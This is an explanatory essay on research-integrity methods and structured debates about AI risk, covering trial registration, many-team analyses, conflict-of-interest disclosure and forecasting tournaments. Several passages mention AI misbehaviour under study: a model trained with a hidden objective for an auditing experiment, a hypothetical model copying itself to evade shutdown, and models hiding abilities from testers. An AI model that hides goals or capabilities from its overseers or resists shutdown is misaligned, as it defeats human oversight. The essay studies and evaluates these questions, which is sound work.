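Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. None of these had registered before publication. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had registered, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

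Other results from the later trials suggest how registration could have made the difference. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half the trials might have reported success, close to the rate among the earlier trials.

However, trials were not randomly assigned to register, and much else changed around 2000. Placebos were about equally common in both periods, so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. But routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

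The public registry opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before then. Many must have registered after they were under way, possibly long after the investigators had chosen a primary outcome. Registration could still have stopped the investigators from changing that outcome, but it is less likely to explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

### What many teams can and cannot settle

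A margin of error normally covers only the uncertainty in the data, while a many-team study also shows how much the answer depends on who does the analysis. In the immigration study, Breznau and colleagues could not explain 95.2% of the variance in the estimates with the design choices and researcher characteristics they identified. Analyses vary outside social science too. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain-imaging data, and no two teams prepared the data the same way.

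Some of this disagreement comes from the question the teams were given. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses at once. With two measures of immigration and six questions about welfare, even one team would get a dozen different answers. He also notes that most of the estimates were close to zero, so the teams had largely confirmed the earlier study. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable, rather than find the best possible test.

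In an earlier project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and their results also differed widely. *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Auspurg and Bruderl, 2021) attributes the differences mainly to an unclear research question. If this is right, organisers could remove much of the disagreement by defining exactly what they want to estimate.

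Adding more teams to a study can't show which answer is correct. If the data are unsuitable, all the teams may be wrong, and if most of them trained in the same discipline, their agreement may reflect that training. Nearly half the researchers in the immigration study had a background in sociology, and a group made up mostly of economists might have agreed on a different answer.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

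The methods described so far are meant to prevent bias, whereas disclosure only warns readers about it. In the heart trials, every later article with a disclosure section reported that at least one author consulted for industry, so the disclosures didn't help readers choose between those articles. Journals began asking for disclosure at about the time that registration spread, so the fall in positive results can't show whether disclosure helped.

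Experiments give more direct evidence, and some of it is discouraging. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. Volunteers who were told about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not enough, and their guesses were worse than when they weren't told.

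Peer reviewers may make no allowance for disclosed conflicts of interest. In a 2019 trial at a journal of emergency medicine, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly chose which reviewers would see the authors' conflicts of interest. The disclosures had no detectable effect on how the reviewers rated the papers. Neither experiment tested whether a disclosure rule discourages researchers from accepting the money, which could be its main benefit.

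If Mara discloses that she owns shares in her employer, Joel still can't tell how far to adjust her risk estimate, or even in which direction. Disclosure is more useful to someone comparing many papers. Barnes and Bero, for instance, could compare reviews of passive smoking only because they knew which authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

### Which AI safety questions these methods fit

Blind analysis suits comparisons in which researchers must interpret what a model did. Suppose Mara's company wants to know whether its new model deceives users less often than the old one. A colleague could remove the models' names and mix the transcripts, and the graders could settle every borderline case before learning which model wrote what. This would also help compare two companies' models, if the graders couldn't recognise either model's style.

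A registered report would suit an evaluation with a fixed outcome, such as whether a safeguard stops a model from helping to make a weapon. The evaluators would choose the requests, the number of attempts and the failure rate that counts as unsafe, and the company would agree in advance to let them publish. Without such a plan, evaluators who want a model to pass have a lot of freedom. With five scoring rules to choose from, each with an independent 30% chance of producing a pass, they would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that did. Journal review may be too slow for a model that the company will replace within months, but an outside evaluator could approve and keep the plan. Registration is less suitable for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour, because nobody can name the outcome beforehand.

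AI researchers can also remove the main weakness of many-team studies, which is that nobody knows the right answer, by building a model with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or its training data, did not. Because the organisers knew the objective, they could tell which teams were right, as well as how far they disagreed. However, success with a planted flaw doesn't guarantee success with one that arises by accident, and four teams are too few to rank the methods they used.

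None of these methods can check a forecast of extinction by 2100. Blind analysis needs a result to hide, and there isn't one yet. A journal that accepted the forecast in advance would wait decades to learn whether it was right. If fifty teams estimated the probability from the same evidence, their answers would show how much the estimate depends on the team, but the average could still be badly wrong. Researchers can apply the methods to shorter-term questions relevant to the forecast, such as whether models hide their abilities from testers, though people may disagree about how much the answers should change it.

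The methods also have little effect on which questions researchers ask. Like adversarial collaboration, they can't settle whether Mara's subject matters more than Joel's.

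## Structured debates between people who disagree about AI risk

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but people who disagree about AI risk can question one another, look for earlier signs that both sides would accept as evidence, and record whether anyone changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has organised two large attempts at this. By the end of the second, each side could state the other's arguments fairly well, but the worried side's estimate of the risk was still more than 100 times the sceptics'.

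### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the figures are probably swapped.

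Participants in the four-stage tournament first made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. Superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments only in the later stages. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations, so participants had a financial reason to be persuasive.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because no one could check in 2022 whether a forecast about 2100 was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The highest scores went to those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately.

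The table gives median forecasts about AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 survive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
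| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030, their estimate was 200 times the superforecasters', though both estimates were tiny.

This gap made little difference to what people wanted to fund. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests they saw work on AI as underfunded. The organisers did not ask which AI research people would fund, so the two groups could still have disagreed about agendas.

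### Why four months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side in the debate about AI risk changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

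That pattern has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. But the same people also expected everyone else's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were, which is harder to explain by timing. They may have spent most of their time with people who shared their worries.

Participants who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower risk estimates, but this is only weak evidence that good judges are less worried. Superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The five AI specialists who predicted others' answers best, the top fifth of their group, gave a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI specialists.

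Fatigue is probably another reason participants did not persuade each other. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants said they had little energy left by the time the two groups met. This makes the tournament weaker evidence that they could not have persuaded each other.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more help. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this project in detail in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They also published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

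The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change those views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

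The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the prospect of regulation or the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the group's mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

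The project was a fuller test of whether sceptics could be persuaded to worry than of whether worried participants could be persuaded to worry less. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The worried participants had no comparable programme on the arguments for being less concerned.

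### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that someone could settle by 2030.

As an invented example, suppose the proposed crux is whether independent testers will catch an AI model copying itself to other computers to avoid shutdown. A worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that testers will catch a model doing this, and would raise her risk estimate to 26% if they did and lower it to 16% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of testers catching a model at 10%. He would raise his risk estimate to 5.5% if they did and lower it to 0.5% if they didn't.

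| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 | 20 |
| If the event happens | 26% | 5.5% | 20.5 | 4.7 |
| If it does not | 16% | 0.5% | 15.5 | 32 |

Each person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each is, must average to their present one. Otherwise they would already expect to move in a particular direction, and should do so now. The worried forecaster's 20% equals 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16%, and the sceptic's 1% equals 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5%. The rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change, so someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would take them to 1%.

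If the event happens, both people become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 19 points to 20.5. Evidence can therefore widen a dispute even when both sides accept it and respond sensibly. If the event doesn't happen, the gap shrinks to 15.5. Beforehand, both expect the gap to shrink on average, the worried forecaster to 17.5 points and the sceptic to 16.

The ratio between their estimates moves the opposite way. If the event happens, the worried forecaster's estimate falls from 20 times the sceptic's to less than five times, because the sceptic's has risen more than fivefold. The difference in percentage points matters more to someone whose spending on prevention should rise in proportion to the risk. Ratios give more weight to changes in very small probabilities, which is why Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale. They think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more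 significant than one from 15% to 18%.

They measured a question's value by how much its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average, as a share of that person's present uncertainty. For a probability p, uncertainty is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. A question with a value of 100% would be as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, resolving the crux would reduce the worried forecaster's uncertainty by about 1.5% on average and the sceptic's by 11%.

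### The cruxes they found

The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows six events that could happen by 2030, with each group's median probability for the event and its median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. Each figure is a separate median, so a group's two catastrophe estimates, weighted by the probability of the event, need not average to its overall estimate the way one person's would.

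| Event | Worried: chance of event | Risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
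| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The evaluators' finding was one of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together, but it would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.5. It would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but that sceptic gave it only a 1% chance of happening. Economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of transformative AI, made no difference to the median person on either side.

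Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance. Such a solution would almost eliminate the worried group's concern but leave the sceptics' estimate unchanged, presumably because most sceptics had other reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely. A major breakthrough in alignment theory could therefore leave the two sides' reasoning as far apart as before.

Among the possible events by 2030, each group found a change of mind by people like themselves the most informative. The worried participants cared most about alignment researchers, and the sceptics about superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted people would mean they had learned something new. However, the comparison is uneven because the question about alignment researchers was about a fall in their estimates, and a sceptic already at 0.1% has little room to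 go lower. Sceptics might have paid more attention to a question about these researchers becoming more worried.

### Testing the explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the debate failed because the two sides misunderstood each other. They asked each side to list the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the other side's own. Both groups knew, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and that worried people think AI companies have incentives to be careless. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out one argument on the worried side's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. But the report quotes only one worried participant making that argument.

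A matching list is a fairly easy test to pass. In a harder test, participants would write the case for the other side, and members of that side would try to tell those essays from ones written by their own side. Some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. But after dozens of hours of discussion, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, and it didn't explain the lasting disagreement in the Delphi study either.

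The two groups differed much more about what would happen after 2030. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group). But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore expected a very long period in which AI was better than people at nearly all mental work but did not control what happened. The institute lists why they expected this as a question for further research.

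The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to AI causing a set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low wellbeing. These estimates were similar partly because the question covered more outcomes and a longer period than the one about 2100. But the definition of catastrophe can't explain the whole gap for this century, because the median estimates for AI killing more than 60% of people by 2100 were still 32% for the worried and 1% for the sceptics.

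Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and doubted that long theoretical arguments help much in forecasting. The worried group tended to start from the fact that other species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and gave theoretical arguments more weight.

One commenter on the summary thought this difference might come from the positions people were defending. A sceptic can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while a worried person has to explain why the future will differ from the past, which takes a longer argument. Another commenter asked whether the worried group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, it may be making an exception for a conclusion it already holds. Researchers could test this by giving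 both groups long arguments about unfamiliar subjects, half of them with a hidden flaw, and checking which ones each group accepts.

The institute also considered whether the two groups differed in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by email, which suggests they may be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the worried group might be more open to experience. But nobody reported giving the participants a personality test, and superforecasters have already chosen to spend a lot of time on forecasting, so their diligence may have little to do with their opinion of AI.

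### Who took part and what they were asked

After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers of the 2023 project tried to address these complaints by recruiting participants worried about AI risk whom Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved.

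That choice created another problem, because Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also paid for the project. The worried participants may have been excellent advocates, but they came largely from one intellectual community. Only two of the 11 sceptics were specialists, so the project can't separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of belonging to that community. A debate between worried safety researchers and unworried machine-learning professors would better separate the two.

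Several questions were also hard to interpret. One asked whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models pursuing sub-goals such as self-preservation. A worried participant replied that the answer depended so much on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report complained on LessWrong that one criterion for another question was much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers to meet.

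Even a clear question can mean different things to the two sides. Asked what follows from an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may imagine a system defying a government, and a sceptic a harmless case that only technically counts. Their answers then partly reflect the opinions the question was supposed to explain. Participants also had only about ten minutes per question for 33 of the questions, so small differences in the crux rankings deserve little weight.

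The format of an answer can matter even more. In a survey of the public for the tournament, people who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave figures about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but the survey did not test them.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute compared these answers with the forecasts in a paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The next table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

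| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on every one. If we treat the two groups as rival theories, each result favours the specialists by a factor of two to four. Multiplying these factors gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. But all four probably have the same explanation, which is that language models improved faster than expected, so the combined factor is likely much closer to 4 than to 65.

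People can also agree that progress will be fast and still disagree about how dangerous it is. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. So a typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would still be less worried than the typical specialist was to begin with. As in the invented example, the shared assumption would reduce the ratio between the two medians (from about nine to six) but widen the gap between them (from 1.8 to 5 percentage points).

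The specialists' advantage did not extend to the other subjects. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the specialists by more. The specialists expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast change in their own field, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture.

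The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their long-run risk estimates, though with 169 people it could easily have missed a weak one. But so far, a good record over three years gives little reason to prefer anyone's forecast for 2100. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

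### How newcomers respond

People who join a forecasting project about AI risk often have settled opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a March 2026 event at Harvard that also drew people who knew little about the subject. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience.

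The 89 people who answered surveys both before and after raised their estimate of the risk from 50.5% to 56.9% on average. Of the 15 who had known a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. The average among those who had known a great deal rose by only three points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest kept theirs the same, but these numbers are too small to show that experts became less worried.

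Before the event, people's familiarity did not correlate significantly with their estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with better-informed people. But the study had no comparison audience, and people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may feel they should agree. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so a repeat by someone without a stake in the argument would be useful.

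If the pattern is real, the first good speaker a newcomer hears could have a lasting influence. A sceptical speaker might have lowered the same people's concern about AI risk by just as much. To test whether the first speaker has a lasting influence, organisers could book a worried speaker and a sceptical one, randomly choose which of them each newcomer hears first, and survey everyone a year later. If the order still affected their views, that would be a reason to suspect that students' views depend partly on which fellowship or department reached them first.

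### A joint statement by rival forecasters

Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 describe very different futures. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

In July 2025, people from both sides of the debate between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in Asterisk that November, lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be open about how they keep their models safe.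 They also thought that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can do but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029.

Beyond that, their views differed greatly. Three authors of *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They also disagreed about how much alignment matters. The three forecasters thought that methods of control other than alignment would fail as AI became superhuman, while Kapoor and Narayanan thought these methods would help to manage it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan have written that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

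The statement is more practical than the results of either of the institute's projects, because a government could act on several of its points without deciding who is right about 2100. But its authors chose to work together and write about what they shared, so it can't show how often other opponents would agree. Their agreement also doesn't make the short-term forecasts accurate. Both groups in the tournament expected slower progress in AI than they got. And if both camps consider an event equally likely, whether it happens can't help observers decide which camp to believe. The authors said they were still working together on measurements that would show which of the two futures was coming.
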